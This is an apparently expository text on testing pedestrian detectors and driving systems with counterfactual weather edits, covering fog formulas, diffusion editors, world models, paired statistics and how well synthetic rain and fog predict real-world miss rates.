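Warner and colleagues avoid measuring sensor errors by assuming the largest ones that a specification would allow. At 50 metres, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. They reason that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model treats the error at each moment separately, whereas a droplet on a lens could cause the same error for several seconds. The assumed distribution makes such a run of similar errors extremely improbable, so the failure estimate could be far too low in rain, even if every error is within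 the specification.

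## Turning ordinary examples into rare-condition examples

Simulated rain is useful only if it resembles what a real camera records. Evaluators can change the weather in a real recording of a dry street instead of building a whole scene in a simulator. The result is a counterfactual example, a copy of a real case in which only one condition and its effects have changed. If a detector found a pedestrian in the dry frame, evaluators can use the copy to test whether it would also have found her in the rain.

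Dry frames are plentiful, and a dry frame edited to show heavy rain can keep its original labels. This avoids the labelling errors that real heavy rain causes, as long as the edit leaves every pedestrian in place.

### The three steps

The standard procedure comes from research on cause and effect, and it has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from the recording what is particular to this case, such as the street, the people and where they stand.
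2. Action: change the condition, for example from dry to heavy rain.
3. Prediction: regenerate whatever depends on the condition, and keep everything inferred in step 1.

An image x can be written as f(u, c), where c is the known conditions and u is everything else about the case. Abduction recovers u from x and c, action replaces c with c′, and prediction computes the new image f(u, c′). *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) carries out these steps with neural networks and stresses that u must stay the same as in the observed case. If u changes, the result is a picture of some rainy street, which can't show whether rain would have hidden this pedestrian.

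Adding rain to an image also requires deciding what the rain should change. Rain wets the road, darkens the sky, leaves drops on the lens and brings out umbrellas, but it doesn't move buildings or change the time of day. If heavy rain falls mostly at night, an editing model may learn that association and turn a noon scene into a midnight one, changing the time of day as well as the weather.

### Fog from a formula

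Fog is the easiest condition to add, because a short formula describes most of what it does to a picture. The droplets scatter away some of the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which makes distant objects look pale. This added light is called airlight. For each pixel,

foggy image = clear image × t + airlight × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

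Here t is the transmission (the proportion of the object's light that reaches the camera), d is the object's distance, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses this formula and defines visibility as the distance at which the transmission falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility.

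At a visibility of 150 metres, β is therefore about 0.02 per metre, the value that *SynFog* (2024) uses for its densest fog. If a pedestrian is 50 metres away, exp(−0.02 × 50), or 37%, of the light from her reaches the camera. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, her coat is at 40, the wall just behind her at 140 and the airlight at 200. In the fog, the coat rises to 141 and the wall to 178, so the contrast that makes her visible falls from 100 to 37. At a visibility of 1,000 metres, the upper limit for fog, 86% of the light from her would reach the camera, so evaluators need to report the fog density they tested.

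The formula needs an accurate distance for every pixel. If the depth map places the pedestrian at 100 metres instead of 50, only 14% of her light gets through and the test is much harder than it should be. The formula also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) calls this a strong assumption, but argues that the images are still good stand-ins for real fog if the transmission is accurate at each pixel. The formula is less suitable at night, because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, which a single airlight value can't describe.

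Rain has no formula this simple, so programmers combine several effects. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) presents DriveWeather, a set of 29,750 matched pairs of driving images. A particle system generates its rain streaks, and a mixed condition adds overcast light, wet streets, droplets on the lens and fog. Each condition has five strengths, so evaluators can look for the strength at which a detector begins to fail. But they can't tell how often each strength occurs on the road until someone matches these program settings to millimetres of rain an hour.

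An older approach applies the same fixed programs to any photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the best-known example, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by blur, digital noise, pixelation and imitation weather at five strengths. Its fog is a random pattern laid over the picture without regard to distance, so it can hide a near object as thoroughly as a far one. ImageNet-C made it easy to compare classifiers, but a car company can't use it to measure how its detector performs at a visibility of 150 metres.

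### Causal generative models

Researchers can also train a network to act as f, using images whose relevant conditions are recorded. Many recent systems use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversible version of this process. Abduction runs it backwards from the original image to a noise pattern, which serves as u. Action changes one attribute and updates any others that depend on it. Prediction then removes the noise under the new attributes.

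The change often comes out too weak, so the researchers strengthen it with guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise once without any attributes and once with them, and combines the two:

estimate = estimate without attributes + ω × (estimate with attributes − estimate without attributes).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary estimate, and with ω = 3 the attributes have three times the influence. But guidance strengthens every attribute in the description, so if a frame's attributes are "heavy rain", "dusk" and "busy street", a high ω may also make the street darker and busier. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification, and they reduce it by giving each group of attributes its own ω. An evaluator could use 3 for the rain and 1 for everything that should stay the same. The user has to specify which attributes depend on which.

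Nobody can photograph the same moment both dry and wet, so there is no correct answer with which to compare the result. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use three indirect checks:

- Composition: if the user changes nothing, the original image should come back.
- Reversibility: if the user adds a condition and then removes it, the original should come back as well.
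- Effectiveness: a separate classifier should recognise the new condition in the edited image.

An editor that ignored every instruction would score perfectly on composition and reversibility, and one that replaced every frame with the same picture of a downpour would score well on effectiveness. Evaluators therefore need all three checks. Even an editor that passes them might produce rain that a classifier recognises but that hides pedestrians less than real rain does.

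Both groups introduce their methods with questions about patients, such as how a disease would have progressed under another treatment. Medical datasets often record the attributes these questions involve. But a street has many more parts, and driving datasets seldom record how rain would affect each one.

### Editing with words

With a text-guided editor, the user describes the change in a sentence and needs no dataset of recorded attributes, but has less control over the result. Rasal and colleagues say that text alone often isn't precise enough for counterfactual questions about real images. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds an explicit causal model to a text-guided system in an attempt to regain some precision.

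*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) presents an automatic test of this kind for image classifiers. One model writes a caption for a photograph. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background, and a filter discards changes that would alter the correct answer. A diffusion model finds a noise pattern that reproduces the original photograph, then generates a new image from that pattern and the changed caption. Finally, the program checks that the change in the image matches the change in the caption.

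The researchers tested the method on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. ResNet-50 correctly classified 79.9% of the original photographs and 74.0% of the edited ones. Accuracy fell by between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points for three other classifiers. As a control, the researchers passed the photographs through the editor without changing the caption. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 79.9%, so regenerating an image does not measurably reduce accuracy by itself.

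Part of the drop may come from wrong labels. Fifteen people examined a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the label is wrong in the other 5%, and ResNet-50 would have been right on about 80% of the originals, wrong labels would account for about 4 of its 5.8 lost points, though the sample is too small to settle this. The drop also doesn't measure performance in any one rare condition, because the edits range from adding thunderstorms to turning a photograph into a sculpture.

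Weather is hard for this type of editor because it affects nearly the whole picture. LANCE keeps the original layout by reusing part of the diffusion model's internal record of it. Prabhu and colleagues found that large changes, including weather, require reusing less of that record. In an editor that works this way, making the rain stronger preserves less of the original scene. Background changes, which include weather, also scored lowest for carrying out the requested edit, at 3.3 out of 5.

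### Editing what an automated car sees

Misplacing the road is a serious error when editing images for a driving test. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited the camera images in a driving simulator and let the car respond to them, while the simulator still calculated the car's movement. They compared three techniques. The first edits the whole image according to a written instruction, the second repaints everything except the road, and the third repaints the surroundings and then refines the whole image so that the parts fit together. Diffusion models took seconds per image, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate them during the drive.

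Between 52% and 99% of the edited images kept the road intact, depending on the technique, and repainting around the road worked best. An automatic check compared the road's shape before and after each edit and rejected images that differed too much. People judged a sample of the image pairs and agreed with each other on 87 of them. The check had accepted 51 of those 87, but people said the road had changed in 3 of the 51, which suggests that about 6% of the accepted images were invalid.

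In 108 simulated drives, the edited scenes exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather and lighting did. Some of these failures could be responses to visual errors that wouldn't appear on a real road, so a high count doesn't show that an editing technique is good. The instruction-based technique caused the most failures and also produced the images that people found least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems.

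Newer image editors seem to make fewer obvious errors. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes a driving system whose developers turned 400 real daytime frames into night scenes and into heavy-rain scenes. For rain, they instructed the editor to make the road wet and leave the layout and every object unchanged. Two people checked every image, including edits that added a pedestrian or removed a car, for incomplete edits, changes to the road or other vehicles, and visible flaws. They rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. The developers used the pairs of original and edited frames to measure how strongly the system's internal representation responded to weather, not how often the system would fail in rain.

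Discarding bad edits after inspection can skew the test set. If the editor usually fails on crowded pavements, for example, the remaining test set will contain too many empty ones, and the measured miss rate will probably be too low. It is better to retry the same frame and to report how many frames never produced a valid edit.

### Driving world models

In a video, every frame must also agree with the others. Puddles have to stay in place, and spray has to follow the wheels. *IntrinsicWeather* (2025) removes the existing weather before rendering the new one. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) gives the user separate control of shadows, lights and geometry. It reports that an earlier editor left sharp shadows on the ground in fog and rain, when there should be no direct sun to cast them. A detector might use such a shadow to find a pedestrian who would be harder to see in real rain.

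Other systems start from a world model, a network that learns from video how scenes develop and can generate what comes next. For *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) had thousands of videos of bad weather but no matching clear ones. They generated a clear version of each video and trained their model to turn that version back into the original, so the model learned from real splashes, reflections and wipers.

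The first version of the model sometimes distorted objects, so the researchers rewarded it for preserving lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles. They outlined these objects in the original and edited videos and measured how closely the outlines overlapped using intersection over union, the ratio used to score models on ACDC. The average rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because weather changes what the outlining program can detect. If a pedestrian's outline disappears in the edited video, the rain may have hidden her or the model may have erased her. A detector that misses her has made an error in the first case but not in the second. Ning and colleagues avoided this ambiguity during training by rewarding the model on videos whose weather it had not been told to change, but evaluators who add rain can't avoid it.

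Waymo has built the most ambitious system of this kind that any robotaxi company has announced. It announced the system on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The system adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, keeps a scene consistent for several minutes and lets the user change events with text while it runs.

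Waymo (2026) says that it trained the world model further so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can write an instruction that changes the weather or the time of day, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change how the Waymo car drives. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have gone first. Methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene fail if the new route strays too far from the old one, but the model can generate what the cameras didn't record. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

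*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes such "what if" drives using the three steps. The recorded and altered drives share the same inferred state up to the moment of change, and only the car's action differs. The survey warns that the model has to represent what causes what, as well as predict accurately. If a Waymo car nearly always gave way in the training videos, the model has seen few examples of how other drivers react when the car doesn't.

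Waymo also shows scenes generated from scratch, including a tornado and a flooded suburban street. These scenes weren't made from ordinary recordings, so evaluators can't compare the same moment with and without the rare condition. The announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated data matches real sensor data, or on how well a car's failures in simulation predict its failures on the road. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what the system can display, but not of how accurate a miss rate measured in its scenes would be.

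### Comparing the two versions of each frame

If the edits are sound, evaluators can use the paired comparison that Miller recommends, with two versions of each frame instead of two versions of the detector. Suppose they take 1,000 dry frames, each with one half-hidden pedestrian, and add moderate rain to all of them. The detector's results are these:

| | Found with added rain | Missed with added rain | Total |
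|---|---|---|---|
| Found when dry | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Missed when dry | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The miss rate rises from 10% to 14%. Only the 50 pedestrians whose result changed contribute to the difference. If b is the number missed only with added rain, c the number missed only when dry and n the number of pairs, then

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(45 + 5 − 40² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

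With 1,000 dry frames and 1,000 rainy frames from different streets, the standard error of the increase would be √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. The 95% interval for the increase is 2.6 to 5.4 points with pairs and 1.2 to 6.8 without them. Separate samples would need about 4,300 frames each to match the precision of the pairs.

With pairs, engineers can also examine the 45 frames in which rain changed the result and check, for instance, whether most of the pedestrians wore dark coats.

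The standard error reflects only the choice of frames, so it would be just as small if the editor were faulty. If 1.82% of edits were bad, as in the first attempts for SparseWAM, and each bad edit erased the pedestrian, about 18 of the 1,000 pedestrians would be missing. The detector would correctly find nobody in those frames, but the evaluators would count up to 18 extra misses, which could account for nearly half of the apparent effect of rain. Evaluators can detect some of this damage by regenerating the dry frames without changing the weather, as Prabhu and colleagues did. That control doesn't reveal errors that arise only when the editor adds rain, so people still have to inspect the pairs, starting with the 45.

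### The effect of rain and performance in rain

Even if an editor adds rain to ordinary frames perfectly, a detector's miss rate on them can differ from its miss rate in real rain. The detector described earlier misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and 20% in heavy rain. Suppose its miss rate in heavy rain is 8% by day and 28% at night, and 60% of real heavy-rain frames were taken at night. Its miss rate in real heavy rain is then 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 28% = 20%. If only 25% of ordinary frames were taken at night, adding heavy rain to them gives a miss rate of 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 28% = 13%.

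Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The detector's miss rate is 20% in the rain that actually falls, and it would be 13% if rain fell on the streets and at the hours of ordinary driving. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains which steps are used to calculate different quantities of this kind. Measuring misses in real rain involves no action step, because the evaluators just select frames in which it was already raining. Estimating what rain would do to a recorded dry frame uses all three steps.

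Evaluators could also take the real rain frames and remove the rain. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night in ordinary weather, the four possible tests give these results:

| Frames | Taken at night | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Ordinary, heavy rain added | 25% | 8% | 28% | 13% |
| Real heavy rain | 60% | 8% | 28% | 20% |
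| Real heavy rain, rain removed | 60% | 1% | 5% | 3.4% |

Adding heavy rain to ordinary frames raises the miss rate by 11 points. Removing it from real rain frames lowers the rate by 16.6 points, because more of those frames were taken at night, when rain raises the miss rate more. The 16.6-point drop is the right measure of how many misses a perfect remedy for rain would prevent. The 18-point gap between real rain frames and ordinary frames slightly overstates this, because it also includes the effect of darkness on its own. Removing rain is harder than adding it, because the editor has to fill in whatever the rain hid and might invent a pedestrian or leave out a real one.

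To calculate the overall miss rate, the evaluators need the 20% figure. Using 13% would put heavy rain's contribution at 0.065 percentage points instead of 0.1. They can correct the edited test by giving each night frame a weight of 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 and each day frame a weight of 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53, which brings the miss rate back to 20%. Alternatively, they can edit a set of frames that is 60% night frames. Both corrections work only for differences that somebody has recorded. If heavy rain also falls more often on motorways or in winter, the evaluators have to adjust for those differences too. They also have to assume that added rain affects the detector as real rain does. They can test this assumption only by comparing edited cases with real ones, as researchers have done in medical imaging.

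### What an edit leaves out

Changing the image doesn't change the physics of the drive. Baresi and colleagues state that their method ignores friction and traction. This doesn't affect a test of whether a detector finds a pedestrian in a single frame, but it matters when the test continues until the car has stopped. At 50 km an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres. If wet brakes and a wet road reduce its braking to 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres. The edited drive would then show the car stopping before it reached a pedestrian 16 metres ahead, although it would hit that pedestrian on a real wet road.

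People also behave differently in the rain. Drivers slow down and leave larger gaps, but the vehicles in an edited recording still move as they did on a dry road. Pedestrians hurry, put up hoods and open umbrellas. By the strict definition of a counterfactual example, an editor should add the umbrellas because they depend on the rain, but the instruction used for SparseWAM was to keep all objects unchanged. Testing on such edits measures the direct effect of rain on the image, while the total effect also includes how people respond. If half of the pedestrians would have carried umbrellas, and an umbrella raised the chance of a miss by 6 percentage points, the miss rate measured on the edited frames would be 3 percentage points too low.

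The car would never have recorded some of these frames in a cloudburst, because the passenger might have cancelled the trip or the car might have avoided a street that tends to flood. Evaluators who add heavy rain to every street in the log will therefore test the detector in places where the car wouldn't have gone, and may have too few examples of the diversions it would have taken. Editing single frames can't correct this, so evaluators need records of where cars and pedestrians go when it rains.

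An edit can also make the original label wrong. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow from their tests because the correct steering angle on a slippery road may differ from the recorded one. A driving system that steered correctly for snow would have appeared to make an error. Labels for objects are more likely to stay correct, but an edit can make the objects too faint to detect. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, only about 2% of the light from a pedestrian 200 metres away reaches the camera. Her label is still correct, but no detector could be expected to find her from that image. Evaluators should decide before the test which pedestrians to count, for example those close enough that the car would already have to brake.

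## Whether generated conditions predict performance in real ones

An edit can keep every label correct and still lead to the wrong miss rate. The added rain may be fainter than real rain, or it may contain patterns that confuse a detector but never occur outdoors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for any such difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. To measure the gap, evaluators need some real examples of the condition and must decide what the generated examples should predict.

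### Direction, ranking and size

Evaluators might want to know whether rain makes a detector worse, which of several detectors copes best, or how much each one's miss rate rises. Suppose they measure the rise for four detectors, in percentage points, first in real heavy rain and then in frames from two different editors:

| Detector | Real rain | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 9 |
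| B | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 19 |

Both editors get the direction of the change right for every detector. The usual measure of error in size is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and real changes. This error is 5.5 points for Editor 1, which halves every effect, and 2.25 points for Editor 2.

Rank agreement depends only on the order. Kendall's tau compares the detectors two at a time:

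τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Editor 1 has a τ of 1. Editor 2 swaps A and B, one of six pairs, so its τ is 0.67. A company that used Editor 2 to find the detector least affected by rain would choose B, although A is better. If the company wanted to know how many pedestrians its detector would miss, Editor 2 would be more useful than Editor 1.

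Many studies report Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes how robotics researchers use it to compare the success rates of several control programs in simulation with their success rates in reality. Editor 1 has an r of exactly 1 and Editor 2 has 0.92, so the correlation can be perfect even when the effects are half their true size. An evaluator who wants to put a miss rate for heavy rain into the weighted sum needs a small error as well as a high correlation.

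### A test on chest X-rays and mammograms

The most thorough comparison of causal edits with real images comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and to grade breast density in mammograms. They trained each of three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) with three random seeds.

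The researchers trained each X-ray classifier on one group of images, such as those from Philips scanners or those of male patients, and measured how its performance changed on the other group. They measured this once with real images from that group and once with edited ones. A causal generative model made the edited images by changing the scanner type or recorded sex while keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. The researchers trained all the mammogram classifiers on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others.

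To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the real X-rays to the original group by age and the proportion with pneumonia, and the mammograms by breast density. Each edited set had the same number of images and mix of diagnoses as its real counterpart. They also tried five simple alterations at a fixed strength: contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of mid-tones most.

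| Change | Results compared | r, edits | τ, edits | Direction correct, edits | r, best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44 |
| Mammogram scanner | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | lower than 0.69 |

The edits were clearly better than the simple alterations at predicting whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on images from the other manufacturer, IDC, than on Philips images. The edits reproduced this improvement, but the simple alterations did not.

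The edits were less consistent at predicting the size of the performance loss. For X-ray classifiers tested on Philips images, their mean absolute error in average precision was 0.017, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. On IDC images it was 0.032, about the same as the 0.031 for plain blur. Errors for mammograms were measured in AUC, a score based on how reliably a classifier ranks images of one class above the rest. The edits usually predicted too small a loss for mammograms. Their worst case was the Senograph 2000D scanner, where their error of 0.031 was barely below the 0.033 for gamma correction. On another scanner, the Lorad Selenia, all five simple alterations had smaller errors than the edits.

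The r of 0.93 is also weak evidence that the edits rank classifiers correctly. The 18 X-ray results form two groups of nine, with losses on Philips images and gains on IDC images, and any generator that reproduces this contrast will have a high r. A τ of 0.49 means that the edits put about 114 of the 153 pairs of classifiers in the right order. In 81 of those pairs, the classifiers were tested on different scanners. If every classifier did worse on Philips images and better on IDC images, the edits must have ordered all 81 correctly, since they always got the direction right. That leaves about 33 correct out of the 72 pairs tested on the same scanner, which is no better than chance. A hospital choosing a classifier for its only scanner needs these same-scanner comparisons.

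Stammel and colleagues give no p-values for their correlations because the pooled results are not independent. The classifiers share architectures, training methods and test images, so 18 results contain less information than 18 separate experiments would.

Two features of the study's design limit what it implies for rare conditions. First, it tests distribution shifts, since no classifier was trained on the group it was tested on. A pedestrian detector, however, has usually been trained on some images of rain, and the differences that remain after such training may be smaller and harder to predict. Second, the generator was trained on images from every scanner and both sexes, including the target groups, though not on the test patients or the diagnoses. The results therefore show how well a generator can reproduce a condition when it has been trained on many examples of it.

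Rare conditions rarely provide many recordings for training a generator. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) describes a driving world model trained on 35 recorded sequences, of which 23 showed fog, one heavy rain, one light rain and none light snow. A generator trained on a single recording of heavy rain can't separate the features common to all heavy rain from those specific to that recording.

Real images for checking the result are also scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has 101 images. If a set of that size showed heavy rain, with one pedestrian per image and a miss rate of 20%, the standard error would be 4 percentage points, so evaluators could not reliably tell a true miss rate of 20% from the 13% they would get by adding perfect rain to ordinary frames.

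Researchers could study this problem by making a common condition artificially rare. For example, they could train a generator on only dry weather and light rain, have it generate heavy rain, and compare the result with held-out real heavy rain. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses this design for detectors, training them on real clear weather and light snow and then testing them in heavy snow.

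### Generated and real weather on the road

Studies of driving images have found that artificial weather ranks models well in some conditions and badly in others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, the dataset of clear daytime streets. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial alterations of medium strength, and on the real bad weather in ACDC. The average score over all the alterations had a correlation of 0.76 with the ACDC score. For individual conditions, the correlations were these:

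| Artificial alteration | Real condition | r |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice on the street image, predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. The artificial fog came from the same family of fixed programs as ImageNet-C, which ignore how far away objects are. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on artificial alterations to compare models, but an r of 0.35 leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in real-fog scores unexplained. They also correlated the models' scores rather than how much each score dropped from clear weather. Some models are better than others at segmenting any street, and this alone would produce a positive correlation.

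Images that people find realistic can still have the wrong effect on a model. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, added rain to Cityscapes images with four generators and asked 77 people which results looked most real. They also ran three segmentation models on the images and on real rain from ACDC:

| Generator | Realism score from people | Effect on segmentation |
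|---|---|---|
| CascadeRS | 2,015 | Close to real rain for one model, too severe for two |
| TPSeNCE | 1,718 | Generally close to clear weather |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 1,604 | Generally close to clear weather |
| PBR | 1,131 | Far more severe than real rain |

An evaluator who chose TPSeNCE for how its images look would conclude that rain hardly affects the models. CascadeRS, the researchers' own generator, came closest to reproducing the effect of real rain, but the effect was the right size for only one of the three models, SegFormer. CascadeRS also uses SegFormer to find the ground on which it paints reflections and puddles, so it may place them where SegFormer already recognises the road. This could make the test easier for SegFormer than for the other two models.

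Differences in place and camera also weaken the comparison, because the generated rain was added to Cityscapes images, while the images of real rain came from ACDC. CascadeRS also doesn't simulate drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC and which Li and colleagues suspected of causing many missed pedestrians.

Fog gives a similar result. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 22 people compared a new fog generator with an older one and preferred the new one in 93% of 440 judgements. But detectors trained on fog from either generator, and then on real fog, performed about equally well in real fog, with a mean average precision of 0.272 for the new generator and 0.279 for the old one. The paper suggests that people judge colour and overall consistency, while detectors depend on the features that identify objects.

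### When generated and real conditions point in opposite directions

In *Drive&Gen* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues, most at Waymo, tested a planner, the part of a driving system that decides where the car should go. They measured its error as the average distance between the path it planned for the next five seconds and the path the car actually took. They then generated videos with the same road layout and traffic but different weather or a different time of day.

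| Videos | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix of conditions | 0.755 | 0.859 |
| Rain | 0.854 | 0.874 |
| Night | 0.737 | 0.876 |

The planner's error was 0.099 higher in real rain than across all real videos, but only 0.016 higher in generated rain than in generated dry weather. The planner did slightly better on real night videos than on real videos overall, but worse on generated midnight videos than on generated noon ones.

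Wang and colleagues point out that planning is easier at night because there is less traffic. The generated videos kept the original traffic and changed only the light. Both results could therefore be correct, as could the earlier miss rates of 13% in added rain and 20% in real rain. The sixfold difference for rain could arise because the generated rain is too mild or because real rain comes with harder traffic. Researchers would have to compare real and generated rain in scenes with similar traffic to find out which.

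*RealEngine* (2025) reports a much smaller gap. It simulates the sensor data of recorded drives, and two driving systems scored within about 1% of their results on the real data. But the simulator reproduced the conditions of the original drives. The test shows that a simulated copy can be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the copy would stay accurate if someone added heavy rain.

### Artificial rain made of real water

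Test tracks and climate chambers spray water in front of real sensors instead of editing images, but the intensity of this rain also needs checking. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a German track, where a setting of 50 mm an hour produced an average of 31.2 mm, and a French chamber, where a setting of 175 mm produced 139 mm. An engineer who relies on the setting may therefore report that a detector worked in 50 mm of rain an hour when it was tested in about 31 mm.

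Matching the intensity of real rain isn't enough to make generated rain realistic. Xia, Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which lidar recorded fewer points from a target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm an hour. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Xia, Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in a small test area and compared them with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They label each path through the spray with the intensity of the real rain it most resembles, such as 11.5 mm an hour, and separately score how realistic the drops are.

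### Predictions checked by staging the condition

Researchers can collect real data on unusual conditions for a robot arm by setting those conditions up. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited images to predict how two control programs would perform under 12 changes, such as different lighting or a person near the table. Their predicted failure rate was the proportion of edited images that were unfamiliar to the control program, judging by its internal representation, so they did not need to run the robot on those images.

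They then staged all 12 conditions and ran more than 500 real trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that raising the table by a few centimetres would lower success rates more than having a person stand close by. In the real trials, the higher table cut one program's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. An error of 19 points is too large for a risk calculation, but predictions like these can help evaluators decide which conditions to stage first.

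### Artefacts mistaken for failures

In *Drive&Gen*, generating a video without changing any condition raised the planner's error from 0.755 to 0.859, nearly seven times the increase from generated rain. Evaluators who compared real dry videos with generated rainy ones would measure an increase of 0.119 and attribute all of it to rain, although 0.104 of it came from generating the video.

Evaluators can check whether the generator itself affects results by using a baseline copy that the same generator was told to leave unchanged. Prabhu and colleagues ran this control and found no loss of accuracy, but the generator's effect varies widely. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports the same control on 500 images shown to a language model that reads images. When the editor was told to preserve the image, the model's answer probabilities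 still moved about a third as far as when the editor removed an object. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the control for each combination of editor and model.

Some artefacts appear only when the generator adds weather. Ning and colleagues found that glare in real images could make an early version of their model add unnatural precipitation. A test on sunny frames would then contain unnatural rain where the light was already difficult. To look for this problem, evaluators can repeat the test with an unrelated generator and check whether the detector fails on the same frames. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) rebuilt a benchmark for image editors with a second generator and found that the rankings stayed largely the same.

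In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), synthetic snow raised the proportion of drones that detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points but hardly changed the proportion of detections that were false. We would expect this if the snow hid the drones, whereas drone-like smudges left by the generator would probably have caused more false detections as well.

### Hard cases that disappear

A generator learns mostly from typical examples, so it may produce typical rain when asked for extreme rain. In the earlier example, the miss rate was 15% in moderate heavy rain, 40% in extreme rain and 20% overall. If the generator produced only moderate heavy rain, the test would report a miss rate of 15% instead of 20%. An editor can also make a blurred pedestrian sharper when it redraws the scene.

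Evaluators can check whether a generator makes hard cases easier by passing real heavy-rain frames through it with an instruction to change nothing. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in the originals and 16% in the copies, the generator has made the frames easier. Evaluators should also compare the distribution of per-image scores in generated rain with the distribution in real rain, because two sets can have the same average even if one lacks the worst frames.

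Filters that remove unrealistic images can have the same effect. Suppose evaluators generate 800 frames of moderate rain and 200 of extreme rain, and a filter keeps 90% of the moderate frames but only 30% of the extreme ones. The miss rate falls from 20% on all 1,000 frames to 16.9% on the 780 that remain. Such filters can be very strict. Tijink and colleagues mention a weather generator whose developers kept only the 4% of images that best matched the written description. For their own study, Tijink and colleagues discarded TPSeNCE images with misplaced effects before showing the rest to people.

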